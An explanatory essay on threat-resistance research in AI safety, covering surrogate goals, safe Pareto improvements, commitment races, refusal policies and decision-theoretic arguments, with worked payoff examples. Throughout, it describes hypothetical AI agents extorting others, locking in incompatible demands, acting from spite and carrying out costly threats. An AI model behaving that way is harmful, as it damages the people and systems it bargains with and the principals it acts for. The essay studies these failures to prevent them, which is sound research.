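# Should AI alignment resources go to making advanced AI resistant to threats?

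## What threat-resistance work is and what the dispute is about

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them want. Some researchers, most of them at organisations that focus on reducing suffering, want part of that field's effort to go to the related problem that people or AI systems may one day threaten an advanced AI to get something from it, and may then carry out the threat. *Threat-resistance work* is research meant to reduce the harm that threats do to or through advanced AI. It includes changes to what an AI values, policies of refusing to give in, and the study of why bargaining breaks down.

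The dispute is about whether this work should get researchers and funding now, ahead of other AI safety work. People disagree mostly about how likely such threats are, whether the proposed remedies would help, and whether the research can wait for AI systems that would do it better.

### A threat over $100

Suppose Bob owns a business and lets an AI agent make some of its decisions. Alice tells the agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless Bob leaves the local market. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the problem of threats against AI agents.

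Alice has made a *threat*, which is a declared intention to harm a target unless it concedes something, where the threatener would otherwise have no reason to do the harm. The last condition excludes ordinary competition, however much it hurts Bob. If the advertisements would bring Alice enough customers to pay for themselves, she would run them whatever Bob did. If Alice instead offered Bob $100 to leave, he could refuse and be exactly where he was before, whereas refusing a threat may leave him worse off than if she had never noticed him.

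In practice, threats are hard to distinguish from mutually beneficial trade, since Bob's agent cannot see Alice's accounts and may not know whether the advertisements would be profitable. Tobias Baumann (2017) also found this distinction difficult in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, and suggested that teaching machine-learning systems to detect threats might be a critical problem in its own right.

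Bob can lose in two ways. If his agent concedes, he gives up the market and Alice keeps her $100. If it refuses and Alice goes ahead, she is $100 poorer, Bob's reputation suffers, and the market does not change hands. The second outcome is an *executed threat*, one that the threatener carries out because the target did not concede. Jesse Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, compares this waste to that of war, because the threatener spends resources on doing harm and may also face retaliation or legal action.

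Once the agent has refused, Alice gains nothing by spending the $100. If she were free to decide at that point, she would keep the money, and an agent that foresaw this could ignore her. She can get around this by making a *commitment*, a binding and visible restriction on her own later choices. For instance, she might give the $100 to a third party with irrevocable orders to buy the advertisements if Bob stays. An AI might have better tools for this than a person has. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents with binding instructions that other parties can audit. The same ability is useful for honest purposes, such as promising to keep to a settlement.

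Bob can also commit to a *refusal policy*, which means never conceding to threats. If Alice believes in his policy before committing herself to a threat, she has no reason to make one. Otherwise, the advertisements run. Baumann also worried that a policy that thwarts threateners gives them a reason to punish whoever adopts it, and that the punishment would fall on what the target really cares about.

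The dispute centres on a different remedy, the *surrogate goal*. This is a goal added to an AI to draw threats away from its original goals. The AI defends it as firmly as the originals, but thwarting it does not harm the principal (whoever the AI acts for, here Bob). Bob instructs his agent to treat Alice burning $100 as just as bad as Alice spending $100 on hostile advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs her the same and is just as likely to get Bob out of the market. If the agent refuses and she follows through, Bob loses nothing.

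For this to work, Alice must believe that the agent really objects to the burning. If the agent objects equally to both threats, she has no particular reason to switch, so Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could also make the agent a little less willing to concede to the original threat. The drawback is that if Alice carelessly overlooks the surrogate goal and threatens the advertisements anyway, the agent will respond to her differently from how Bob would otherwise have wanted.

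Even when the surrogate goal works as intended, Bob may still lose the market. It removes the damage from an executed threat but leaves Alice's power to extort about the same. Its appeal is that Alice loses nothing and so has no reason to resist it, though many readers will find it an odd thing to want. A surrogate goal is one kind of *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

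This can happen even if Bob's agent has perfect *intent alignment*, meaning that it is trying to do what its overseers want. In a sense, intent alignment is what gives Alice leverage, because an agent indifferent to Bob's reputation would ignore the advertisements. Baumann describes the same mechanism with higher stakes. If an AI controls important resources and has learned human preferences, other AIs have a motive to extort it, and the most effective threat might be to violate those preferences as badly as possible, for example by killing people. The mechanism behind a $100 quarrel could therefore also create an *s-risk*, a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Much of the dispute is about whether threats will ever cause suffering on that scale.

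### Where the idea came from

*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), traces the proposal to unpublished work that Caspar Oesterheld did at CLR in 2016. CLR is a research organisation concerned with s-risks from AI. Baumann heard the idea from Oesterheld in conversation, published it in 2017 and coined the term "surrogate goals".

In Baumann's illustration, Alice is the victim and fears death threats, so she comes to care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Such spheres do not occur by accident, so the new goal hardly interferes with her life until somebody threatens to make one.

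Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure in AI alignment, independently had a similar idea but thought it failed, because an agent with such a goal would have reasons to change its values again. Baumann thought a commitment against further changes might prevent this, but admitted that it was unclear how to implement one. Baumann also acknowledged not knowing how the scheme would work with many agents, or how to keep threats against the sphere exactly as attractive as threats against Alice's life while technology and prices changed.

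CLR's January 2020 agenda, written by Clifton, placed the idea within a much larger programme on catastrophic failures of cooperation among actors with transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The agenda covered extortion alongside war and arms races, and described surrogate goals as a "little-discussed proposal", one of several strategies for peaceful bargaining. Clifton also pointed out that people with narrow but powerful AI tools could cause such failures, even without autonomous, agent-like AIs.

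Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer then formalised the idea mathematically in a 2022 paper and gave it a more general name, safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). In February 2026 CLR held a workshop on how AI companies might make SPIs more likely to be used. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, outside guests pressed for clearer concepts and for tests for unambiguously bad behaviour in models. DiGiovanni's SPI agenda followed in April and sets out three lines of work: testing whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out SPIs, working out when agents would individually choose an SPI, and preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants. In the same month Oesterheld and colleagues published their experiments on giving surrogate goals to agents built on language models.

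CLR's requests of AI companies are fairly modest at this stage, and its larger request is for researchers' time. DiGiovanni hopes to persuade technical staff to keep SPIs available where doing so takes few resources, and explicitly does not ask for resource-intensive or far-reaching changes to how companies train their models.

### Who disagrees with whom

CLR is the main advocate, and the smaller Center for Reducing Suffering works on related questions. Much of the support comes from people with *suffering-focused* views, who prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. DiGiovanni argues for SPIs in particular because they are robust. The parties need not agree on what a fair deal would be, and the standard examples don't change anyone's bargaining power, so the intervention has fewer ways to backfire. The forum post *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* goes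 further and ranks work on s-risks from AI above alignment itself. It argues that alignment sets humanity against every AI with different values, whereas any reasonably rational AI would want to adopt a good way to avoid destructive conflict.

Some people whose main focus is not reducing suffering are also concerned about bargaining. In *AMA*, a public question session in 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed problems outside alignment that suggest useful work. One was that AIs might negotiate badly and help bring about rash binding commitments. This is one item in a long list, so it supports taking the problem seriously but gives no reason to rank it first.

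A second camp would leave the research to *aligned successors*, which are later, more capable AIs that are intent-aligned and could take over research now done by people. Leaving a problem to them instead of working on it now is called *deferral*. People who favour deferral can accept everything above about threats and still think that human effort today adds little. A reader made an early version of this argument in a comment under Baumann's post, saying that an AI able to work out what humanity would want on reflection could just as easily devise one elaborate variant of the idea without help.

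The bold argument from the forum post is especially vulnerable to this objection. If every rational AI would adopt a good remedy, it is not obvious why people must supply one. A commenter under *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?* pointed out that the argument works only if some intelligences avoid conflict and others don't, because then people have a reason to make sure they build the kind that does. Another reader, who counts AI conflict as a top priority, agreed and preferred to argue from reasons why some rational AIs would not avoid conflict by default. DiGiovanni also concedes a good deal to this camp, expecting that AIs will probably use SPIs without help. The disagreement with CLR is therefore narrower than it first looks. It concerns the chance that AIs won't use SPIs without help, and what people would have to do beforehand to lower that chance.

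The third camp finds the scenarios too speculative to plan for. The advocates' own writing partly supports this doubt. Clifton often discusses cooperation failures in abstract terms because the timing and form of transformative AI are uncertain. DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may show up in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and that it is unclear how well evidence from today's models will apply to later ones.

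Calling this work "speculative" can mean that threats are unlikely to be carried out on a terrible scale, or that nobody knows enough about such threats to direct research at them, which could be true even if they were quite likely. Clifton's reply, that the possible consequences are grave enough to justify research despite the uncertainty, answers the first complaint better than the second. Sceptics of either kind tend to prefer ordinary alignment work, which deals with a failure they consider more likely and easier to study, in which a powerful AI does not care about people.

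### What the case for priority depends on

The value of doing threat-resistance work now depends on the expected loss from executed threats (how bad they would be, weighted by how likely they are) and the share of that loss the work could avert. The work adds less the more likely it is that the same result would be achieved in time anyway.

Bob faces the same calculation on a smaller scale. Suppose a consultant offers to install a surrogate goal in his agent today. The benefit is the product of three quantities: the damage Bob expects from advertisements that Alice actually runs, the share of that damage the surrogate goal would deflect, and the probability that the agent's next software update won't add the feature before Alice makes her move. Bob would waste the consultant's fee if he expected no damage, if the surrogate goal would not fool or satisfy Alice, or if the update would arrive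 in time anyway, because any one of these makes the product zero.

The phrase "in time" refers to two dangers. A conflict might break out before anyone has put a remedy in place, or an early decision might make a later remedy impossible or unattractive (*lock-out*). CLR puts more weight on lock-out, partly because asking developers to avoid it is less controversial than asking them to install SPIs early.

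Priority over other work therefore needs all of the following to hold, at least roughly:

1. Capable AIs, or people using them, would sometimes carry out threats, even though this costs the threatener and gains nothing from a target that has already refused.
2. Surrogate goals, other SPIs, refusal policies or something else from the same research would avert a good part of the harm in real systems.
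3. The harm is large enough to matter after an honest discount for how unlikely it is.
4. Waiting for aligned successors would lose something that they could not recover.
5. The work does more good than the next best use of the same people and money, after subtracting any harm it does by accident.

People can accept most of this list and still reject the conclusion. Someone might believe that AIs will make terrible threats and that surrogate goals would deflect those threats, but still spend the money on alignment because they expect aligned successors to install surrogate goals in time.

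The claim that AIs would carry out threats is also in tension with the claim that the work cannot wait. An AI that can make credible commitments and verify those of others might well be able to find an SPI. The case for acting now therefore depends on there being a period when AIs can make dangerous commitments but still reason poorly about whether to make them. DiGiovanni thinks such a period is possible, because general progress in capabilities may not bring careful reasoning about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. If general progress does bring such reasoning early enough, the work is much less urgent.

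## How capable AIs could come to carry out threats

Fighting wastes resources, and so does carrying out a threat against a target that has already refused. Suppose two AIs dispute 100 units of a resource. The stronger one would win a fight 80% of the time, and each would use up 10 units by fighting, win or lose. The stronger AI would net 70 units on average from a fight, and the weaker one 10. Any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 70 and 90 units is better for both. Capable agents should be able to find such a split, so it is puzzling that they would ever fight.

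The same puzzle arises about wars between states. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states go to war mainly because they have private information about their own strength and resolve, or because they cannot bind themselves to keep a settlement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies this kind of model to a war between humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human capabilities, and argues that both problems are especially likely there. The series of posts that includes the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) adds two more causes of conflict, incompatible commitments and preferences for conflict itself.

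### Which of these causes capability removes

Private information can prevent a deal even when a good one exists. Suppose the weaker AI suspects the stronger one of bluffing and puts its own chance of winning at one in two. It then expects 40 from a fight and won't settle for less. The stronger AI won't settle for less than 70, so the two minimums add up to 110, which is more than there is to divide. The stronger AI can't fix this by telling the truth, because a bluffer would make the same claim. Threats have the same problem, because the target doesn't know whether the threatener is serious and the threatener doesn't know how much the target would put up with.

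More capable AIs may be better able to prove what they say. An AI could let the other side inspect a copy of itself, which no government can do. It would still have to show that the copy was genuine and avoid revealing secrets the other side could exploit. Goldstein also points out that AI systems are hard to interpret, that their capabilities are hard to measure, and that humans and AIs analyse information differently. Greater capability should therefore eventually reduce this cause of conflict, but perhaps not by the time AIs first bargain over something important.

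The inability to commit matters most when the balance of power is changing. Suppose two AIs are equally strong today, but by next year one of them will be able to win four fights out of five. It can promise to keep to an equal split, but next year it will have an incentive to demand more. The other AI expects a payoff of 40 from fighting now and between 10 and 30 from a later settlement, so it does better to fight now unless its rival can make the promise binding. Greater capability helps here if it lets AIs make binding promises more reliably.

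Unfortunately, the same ability to bind themselves can lead two agents to make incompatible commitments, which they may discover only when it is too late to back down. Agents that can't bind themselves can always back down at the last moment.

Making an AI more capable does not remove a preference for conflict. *Spite* is the desire for another agent to do badly, as an end in itself, and a spiteful AI that becomes more capable will be better at hurting others. An AI that is unusually willing to take risks may also prefer a fight to a safe compromise. Only changing what the AI wants would remove this cause of conflict, and people might influence what it wants by choosing its training environments.

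Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, coined the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the optimistic view that sufficiently advanced AIs will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The hypothesis is plausible for problems of private information and broken promises, where everybody gains from better tools. It is weaker where one side can use the tools to get more for itself, and it doesn't cover AIs that want conflict or aren't yet advanced enough to cooperate this well.

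### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener would gain 100 if its target conceded, and carrying out the threat would cost it 20. Making the threat costs nothing, and the threatener has committed itself to follow through. If it believes the target will concede with probability *p*, its expected gain is

100*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 120*p* − 20.

This is positive whenever *p* is greater than 1 in 6. More generally, a threat with gain *g* and cost *c* has positive expected value when *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*). If carrying out the threat cost only 1, a 1% chance of concession would be just enough. At a cost of 100, the threatener would need a chance above 50%, and at 400, above 80%.

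Now suppose the threatener believes that *p* is one half. It expects to gain 40, so it commits itself and makes the threat. If this target has a refusal policy, the threatener's commitment prevents it from backing out, so it loses 20 and the target suffers the harm. Both would have been better off if the threatener had known about the policy.

A threatener may carry out a threat because it is wrong about an individual target, even if its beliefs about targets in general are accurate. If half of all targets concede, a threatener that knows this will carry out half of its threats and still gain 40 on average. If only slightly more than one in six concede, it will carry out almost five in six of its threats and still make a small gain. Targets may therefore suffer a great deal of harm from threats that barely benefit the threatener.

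The loss of 20 is a net figure, which reputation can raise or lower. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible and may earn the threatener fear or respect, as it can in the mafia. If this were worth 15 to the threatener, the net loss would be only 5, and making a threat would be worthwhile at any chance of concession above 1 in 21. According to the article, though, such signals would probably hurt the threatener in most cases, because others come to see it as dangerous. Retaliation would increase the loss further.

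Spite affects the calculation in the same way as a reputation for ruthlessness. An AI that values the target's suffering at 15 also has a net loss of 5 from carrying out the threat. If it valued the suffering at more than 20, it would do the harm without demanding anything, so the harm would no longer fit the definition of a threat.

### Two demands for 60%

DiGiovanni describes a conflict that neither side intends. Two AIs contest a resource, and each can lock a successor into demanding 60% of it. Each can verify that the other has done so only after a delay. If both lock in their demands during that delay, the demands total 120% of the resource and neither side can back down.

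Under modest assumptions, even an AI that isn't reckless could do this. Suppose the resource is worth 100. If both AIs wait, they split it equally. If one locks in its demand and the other waits, the first gets 60 and the second gets 40. If both lock in, they fight and get nothing. An AI that puts the other's chance of locking in at 10% expects 54 from locking in and 49 from waiting. Locking in is better as long as that chance is below 20%.

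If both AIs think this way, they fight. They may fight even if neither has misjudged the odds. If each locks in its demand 20% of the time and knows that the other does too, neither can do better by changing its behaviour, and both will lock in, and so fight, 4% of the time.

An AI in this example expects the other side to give way and accepts a small chance of being wrong. A ruinous war can therefore happen even though no AI would start a war it expects to be ruinous. Each side can choose sensibly given what it knows beforehand and still end up with an outcome that everyone regrets.

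The objection still has some force, because AIs have more reason to avoid a worse war. If each AI lost 1,000 in a fight instead of ending up with nothing, locking in would be worthwhile only if the chance of a clash was below about 1%. But the prospect of such a war also gives the other AI a stronger reason to wait, and an AI that knows this may become more confident that its own demand will succeed. Higher stakes therefore make each war worse, but it isn't obvious whether they make wars more or less frequent.

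Making the demands conditional may not fix this. Suppose each AI demands 60% *unless* it verifies that the other has made an incompatible commitment. One AI may see the other's condition, lock in a demand of its own, and wait for the other to withdraw. The AI that withdraws then gets 40%, the same as if it had never committed to anything. An AI that foresees this has a reason to leave out the condition, and so does its rival.

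Conditional commitments work better when both sides want the same outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. An AI can promise to cooperate only with players that have made the same promise, so a traitor can't exploit it. This doesn't help much when the AIs agree to avoid a fight but disagree about who should get the larger share.

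The rush to commit before the other side does is called a *commitment race*. Daniel Kokotajlo illustrates it in *The Commitment Races problem* with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw out their steering wheel wins, since the other can then only swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

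In Kokotajlo's account, an agent that cares only about the future consequences of its choices makes threats when it expects them to work, and gives in to credible threats because resisting would be worse. Such an agent wants others to learn about its commitments before it learns about theirs. Being first therefore depends on what each agent knows when it chooses, and clock time is only a rough guide. Wanting to be first also pushes agents to commit before they have thought carefully.

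Even a wish to resist bullying can lead to war. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each modify themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Both rules are reasonable, but they can recommend different splits, so when the AGIs meet years later, each sees the other as a bully.

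One objection is that humans rarely ruin themselves over threats. Kokotajlo replies that an AGI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, that others might find the commitment easier to believe, and that some AGIs would be harder to retaliate against than people are. These are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the human record, but they don't show how often AGIs would make such commitments. Kokotajlo argues only that the stakes justify much more thought about preventing disaster, not that disaster is the default outcome.

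### Agents that never give in

A different objection is that AIs can avoid threats by never giving in, because then nobody has a reason to threaten them. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) makes this argument with a story about an AI that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can perfectly predict the AI from its source code has written a virus that will crash the market. If the researcher releases it, the AI can prevent the crash only by paying $100 million within a day. Otherwise the AI and the researcher each lose at least $150 million. The researcher will release the virus only if almost certain that the AI will pay.

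Most academic decision theorists use *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it causes. Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so an AI that follows this theory pays. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. Against an AI that would refuse, the researcher never releases it, and the AI keeps all its money. (With these figures, the earlier formula gives a threshold of at least 60%, so even a much less cautious researcher would need to think payment more likely than not.)

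Two other theories recommend refusal. Under *functional decision theory*, an agent chooses as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure has an influence, including in the mind of someone predicting it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare the causal theorist's reasoning to imagining that a calculator gives the wrong answer to a sum while the rest of arithmetic stays the same. If the AI's procedure had a different output, an accurate predictor would have made a different prediction. *Updateless decision theory* gives a similar result. Under it, an agent chooses a whole policy from the point of view of an agent that hasn't yet seen its situation, and keeps to that policy even after receiving a threat.

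Both theories let an agent behave as if it had made the best possible commitment beforehand. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that such an agent can get the same results as one that committed, even if it never had the opportunity to commit. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls this "costless commitment" but notes that it works better the more accurately the opponent can predict the agent.

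Many philosophers reject the claim that refusing is rational once the threat has arrived. In a 1984 story by Derek Parfit, two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. The slave escapes by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats. Then the bomber forgets this and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave refuses, and they both die. Parfit thought it was rational to *become* a person who ignores threats but irrational to ignore this one. More recently, Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explained why the theory has had difficulty gaining acceptance in academic philosophy and why Schwarz, who refereed a paper on it for a journal, thinks it is wrong.

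This dispute matters less for predicting AI behaviour than it may seem. An AI that follows causal decision theory can commit to a refusal policy before any threat arrives, and will want to if it expects the policy to deter enough threats. The bigger problem for the refusal argument is that refusing protects an agent only from threateners that take its policy into account, which the bomber with a bad memory does not.

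Suppose 70% of targets always refuse, 30% always concede, and a threatener can't tell them apart. The threatener again gains 100 when a target concedes and loses 20 when one refuses, so it threatens everyone and gains an average of 16 per target. The targets who refuse are harmed because others concede. Threatening everyone would lead to an average loss only if more than five in six targets refused.

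If a threatener can tell refusers from conceders with 90% accuracy, it will not threaten targets that look like refusers, because the chance that such a target would concede is under 5%. Refusers then face a threat only one time in ten. Good prediction therefore makes a policy of refusing much more valuable, and AIs that can inspect one another may predict very well. But refusing has this benefit only if the threatener looks at its target before committing and lets what it sees affect its decision.

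### Threateners that committed first

DiGiovanni replies to the refusal argument that a threatener may commit to a threat before it learns that the target will refuse. Nobody would threaten a target they knew would refuse, but the threatener may have expected the target to have some other policy. By the time the two meet, it is too late for either to change, though each had meant to shape the other's incentives.

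In the comments on DiGiovanni's 2026 agenda, a reader argued that smart agents would solve this without any special theory of bargaining, as long as they followed functional or updateless decision theories. The reader cited a policy that is less rigid than outright refusal, which Yudkowsky has explained with a game in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player demands $6 and you think $5 is fair, you should accept with a probability slightly below 5 in 6. The other player then gets a little under $5 on average and would have done better to ask for a fair share. You still reach a deal most of the time, even if the other player made the demand before you had thought about the game.

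This is better than always refusing, especially when a fight would be terrible for both sides. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 100 in a crash, gains 5 by forcing the other to swerve, and gets 2 from a fair arrangement. If one driver refuses to swerve, the other can swerve 97% of the time and the first will still average less than the 2 from a fair arrangement. They then crash 3% of the time instead of every time, as they would if both refused to swerve.

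However, the policy helps much less when the threatener would lose little by following through. If the threatener would gain 100 from a concession and lose only 20 by carrying out the threat, the target must concede less than one time in six to make the threat unprofitable. A threatener that has already committed itself will then do the harm more than five times out of six. The policy also depends on what each side considers fair. If each of two AIs sincerely believes that it deserves 60% of a resource, and a failure to agree leaves both with nothing, each will reject the other's demand slightly more than a third of the time.

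DiGiovanni replied in the comments that the reader had missed the point. The policy makes it a bad idea to threaten someone *known* to follow it, but it doesn't stop a threatener who wrongly guesses that the target doesn't. DiGiovanni also doubted that functional decision theory, as usually defined, implies that an agent should never give in.

Defenders of the policy also reply that the timing of a commitment shouldn't matter. Suppose an agent makes itself unable to respond to anything, like a rolling boulder, in the hope that others will get out of the way. A wise target will swerve to avoid a natural boulder but not one that somebody set rolling to make the target swerve. If all targets behave like this, nobody gains by becoming a boulder.

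This is a good argument for adopting the policy, but it doesn't answer DiGiovanni's main objection. The target has decided not to respond to the threatener's commitment because it would lose bargaining power if it did, and the threatener can decide not to respond to the target's policy for the same reason. Two updateless agents that both do this are again playing Chicken, and each will refuse to swerve if its earlier beliefs made it confident enough that the other would. Updatelessness may prevent careless commitments, such as those of an agent that hadn't thought of a fairer split, but it doesn't give the two agents the same earlier beliefs.

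A target could try to protect itself by refusing to find out what the threatener has committed to. If a driver in a game of Chicken wears a blindfold, the opponent gains nothing by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. But an opponent who doesn't expect the blindfold, or doesn't notice it in time, may still throw out the wheel, and the two can crash.

Targets may have an advantage over threateners. Many targets share an interest in making threats unprofitable and could cooperate to do so. Fair demands are also safer than greedy ones because a wider range of agents will accept them. Nobody has shown that these advantages are strong enough to stop nearly all threats from being carried out, and a threatener with little to lose might not care about them.

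### Questions of logic and questions of likelihood

Advocates of threat-resistance work have the stronger case on the logical parts of this dispute. Rational agents won't necessarily avoid conflict just because it harms them. A policy of refusing to give in to threats doesn't guarantee safety unless the threatener learns about it in time and responds to it. The claim that sufficiently rational AIs would never carry out threats needs an additional assumption, such as that they would all reason about bargaining in much the same way and know this about one another.

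The advocates' estimates of how often capable AIs would carry out threats are less alarming than their examples. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to generally avoid catastrophic conflict, and doesn't expect extremely aggressive demands to be normal. Kokotajlo thinks that AGIs with roughly human bargaining skill would most likely talk, squabble, perhaps fight occasionally, and eventually form a stable society. Both still consider the remaining risk large enough to work on. A sceptic could agree with all their arguments but think the risk is ten times smaller.

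Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, which suggests that AIs that learn how to bargain from people might concede often enough to make threats worthwhile. But kidnapping for ransom is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. AIs might set up a similar system to suppress threats, although they would need to do it before the first serious threats.

The danger depends largely on whether there is one correct way to bargain that every sufficiently capable agent would discover. Yudkowsky thinks there probably is, and that only foolish agents would get into commitment races. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, has thought about the problem since 2009 without making much progress, and is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. If Yudkowsky is right, the danger comes mainly from AIs that are powerful but not yet wise enough to find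 the solution. If there is no such solution, greater intelligence might not stop two AIs from making incompatible demands.

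## How surrogate goals and related bargaining rules work

If capable AIs will sometimes carry out threats, one response is to reduce the harm those threats do. A surrogate goal does this by changing what happens when the target refuses. It leaves threats about as common, whereas a refusal policy tries to make them rarer.

### Setting up a surrogate goal

As with Bob's agent and the burned $100, the principal picks a harmless outcome that a threatener could bring about as easily as the real harm. The AI must then respond to threats of this outcome (*surrogate threats*) exactly as it would to threats of real harm. Threateners who can confirm this, perhaps by inspecting the AI, can then threaten the harmless outcome instead.

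Take the threatener that gains 100 from a concession and loses 20 by following through. Suppose that the target concedes 30% of the time, that conceding costs it 100, and that an executed threat does it 200 of harm. Without a surrogate goal, the target's expected loss from each threat is

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 200 = 170.

With a surrogate goal that works perfectly, the threatener carries out the harmless threat instead, and the expected loss is

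0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 0 = 30.

The threatener expects 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 in both cases, so it has no reason to resist the change. The target loses 140 less per threat, and nobody is worse off.

This saving depends on the AI continuing to concede to surrogate threats 30% of the time. The principal loses nothing when the AI refuses a surrogate threat, so the principal would now like the AI to refuse more often. But if the AI conceded only 10% of the time, a threatener would expect to lose 8 by making a surrogate threat. It would go back to threatening real harm, from which it still expects to gain 16.

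Oesterheld and colleagues see a practical advantage in leaving the AI's concessions alone, because the principal then doesn't have to assess its bargaining position. Someone who adopts a refusal policy has to judge whether they can get away with it.

The AI doesn't need to care about the harmless outcome, as long as it concedes as though it did. DiGiovanni calls this property *concession equivalence* and defines it with a cost ratio, α. A target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat of real harm that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. At α = 1, the threatener is indifferent between the two. A ratio slightly above 1 gives it a small reason to choose the surrogate threat.

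A larger ratio can compensate a threatener who suspects that the surrogate goal is fake. Suppose α is 1.25. The threatener then loses 16 by carrying out a surrogate threat, compared with 20 for a real one. Both threats have a 30% chance of success, so switching to the surrogate raises the threatener's expected payoff from 16 to 18.8 if the surrogate goal is genuine. The AI would never concede if the goal were fake, so switching is worthwhile only if the threatener puts the chance of a fake below about 8%. If α is 2, the threatener loses only 10 by carrying out the surrogate threat and will tolerate up to a 21% chance of a fake.

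However, when threateners would lose less by carrying out a threat, they have reason to threaten more targets. A threatener who would lose 20 can expect to gain from making the threat if the chance of concession is above 1 in 6. If the loss is only 10, the chance needs to be above 1 in 11. A generous ratio therefore draws more threats away from what the principal cares about but may also attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

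### Improvements that hold whatever the agents would have done

Surrogate goals belong to the wider class of safe Pareto improvements, which have a short formal definition. Let **p** be the list of programs that the agents would originally follow, where a program is a full set of conditional commitments about how to bargain. Let *u*ᵢ(**p**) be agent *i*'s payoff when they all follow them. A transformation **f** of these programs is an SPI if

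*u*ᵢ(**f**(**p**)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(**p**) for every agent *i* and every **p** in *P*,

where *P* is the set of original programs under consideration. In other words, the new programs weakly Pareto-dominate the old ones. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, also require that somebody is strictly better off for at least one **p**, which rules out the transformation that changes nothing.

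The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every **p**, so nobody has to predict how the agents would have bargained. In the earlier example, two AIs dispute 100 units of a resource, and a war would net them 70 and 10 on average. Suppose they agree that if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and honour the result. Each then saves the 10 units it would have spent fighting, so they expect 80 and 20 instead. If bargaining succeeds, nothing changes. DiGiovanni calls this *simulated conflict*. A lottery with the same odds would work just as well.

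*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) starts from a different set-up, in which each principal sends a representative to play a game on its behalf. By default, the principals would tell their representatives to play as well as they can. They can instead jointly agree to forbid some options and have the representatives value the outcomes differently. For instance, they might forbid a real attack, allow a harmless substitute, and tell the representatives to treat the substitute as equally bad. Such an agreement is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) if every principal is sure to end up at least as well off, by its own true preferences, as it would have been by default.

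To show this without predicting how the representatives will play, Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions. The first is that removing an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does won't change how the representatives play. The second is that the representatives will play two games the same way if relabelling the options and rescaling each player's payoffs would turn one game into the other. Under these assumptions, a representative who would have ordered a real attack in the original game will order the harmless one in the new game.

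The principals must be able to verify which preferences the other side's representative is acting on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that this takes a great deal of transparency, which seems unattainable when people with a stake in the outcome make the decisions in their own heads. They propose a *token game* instead, in which the players write their moves on pieces of paper and reveal them simultaneously. The moves mean nothing in themselves, but the players have already committed to act in the real world according to the result. Others can check afterwards whether they did, so a court could enforce the agreement.

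*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with a version of Chicken in which one player, Bob, can also concede outright. If he does, the other player, Alice, gets 8 and he gets 0. Bob always does better by swerving than by conceding, so he would never concede. But 8 is more than their combined payoff from any other outcome, and they can share it through payments. They agree to play a token game with the payoffs below (Alice's come first).

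| Moves | Original game | Token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Alice dares, Bob swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Alice swerves, Bob dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the structure of the game stays the same. Suppose Alice and Bob each expect to dare while the other swerves. Neither will accept an ordinary compromise, since each expects to get 5 without one. Both can accept the token game, because it still pays 5 to whoever is right and pays more than the original game would to whoever is wrong.

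If both players dare in the token game, they hold a lottery that makes them really crash 5 times out of 12. A clash must remain bad for Alice and Bob because they still have their original preferences and would otherwise play differently. A surrogate goal avoids this requirement by changing what the AI tries to prevent, so the AI can treat an outcome as terrible even though its principal doesn't mind it.

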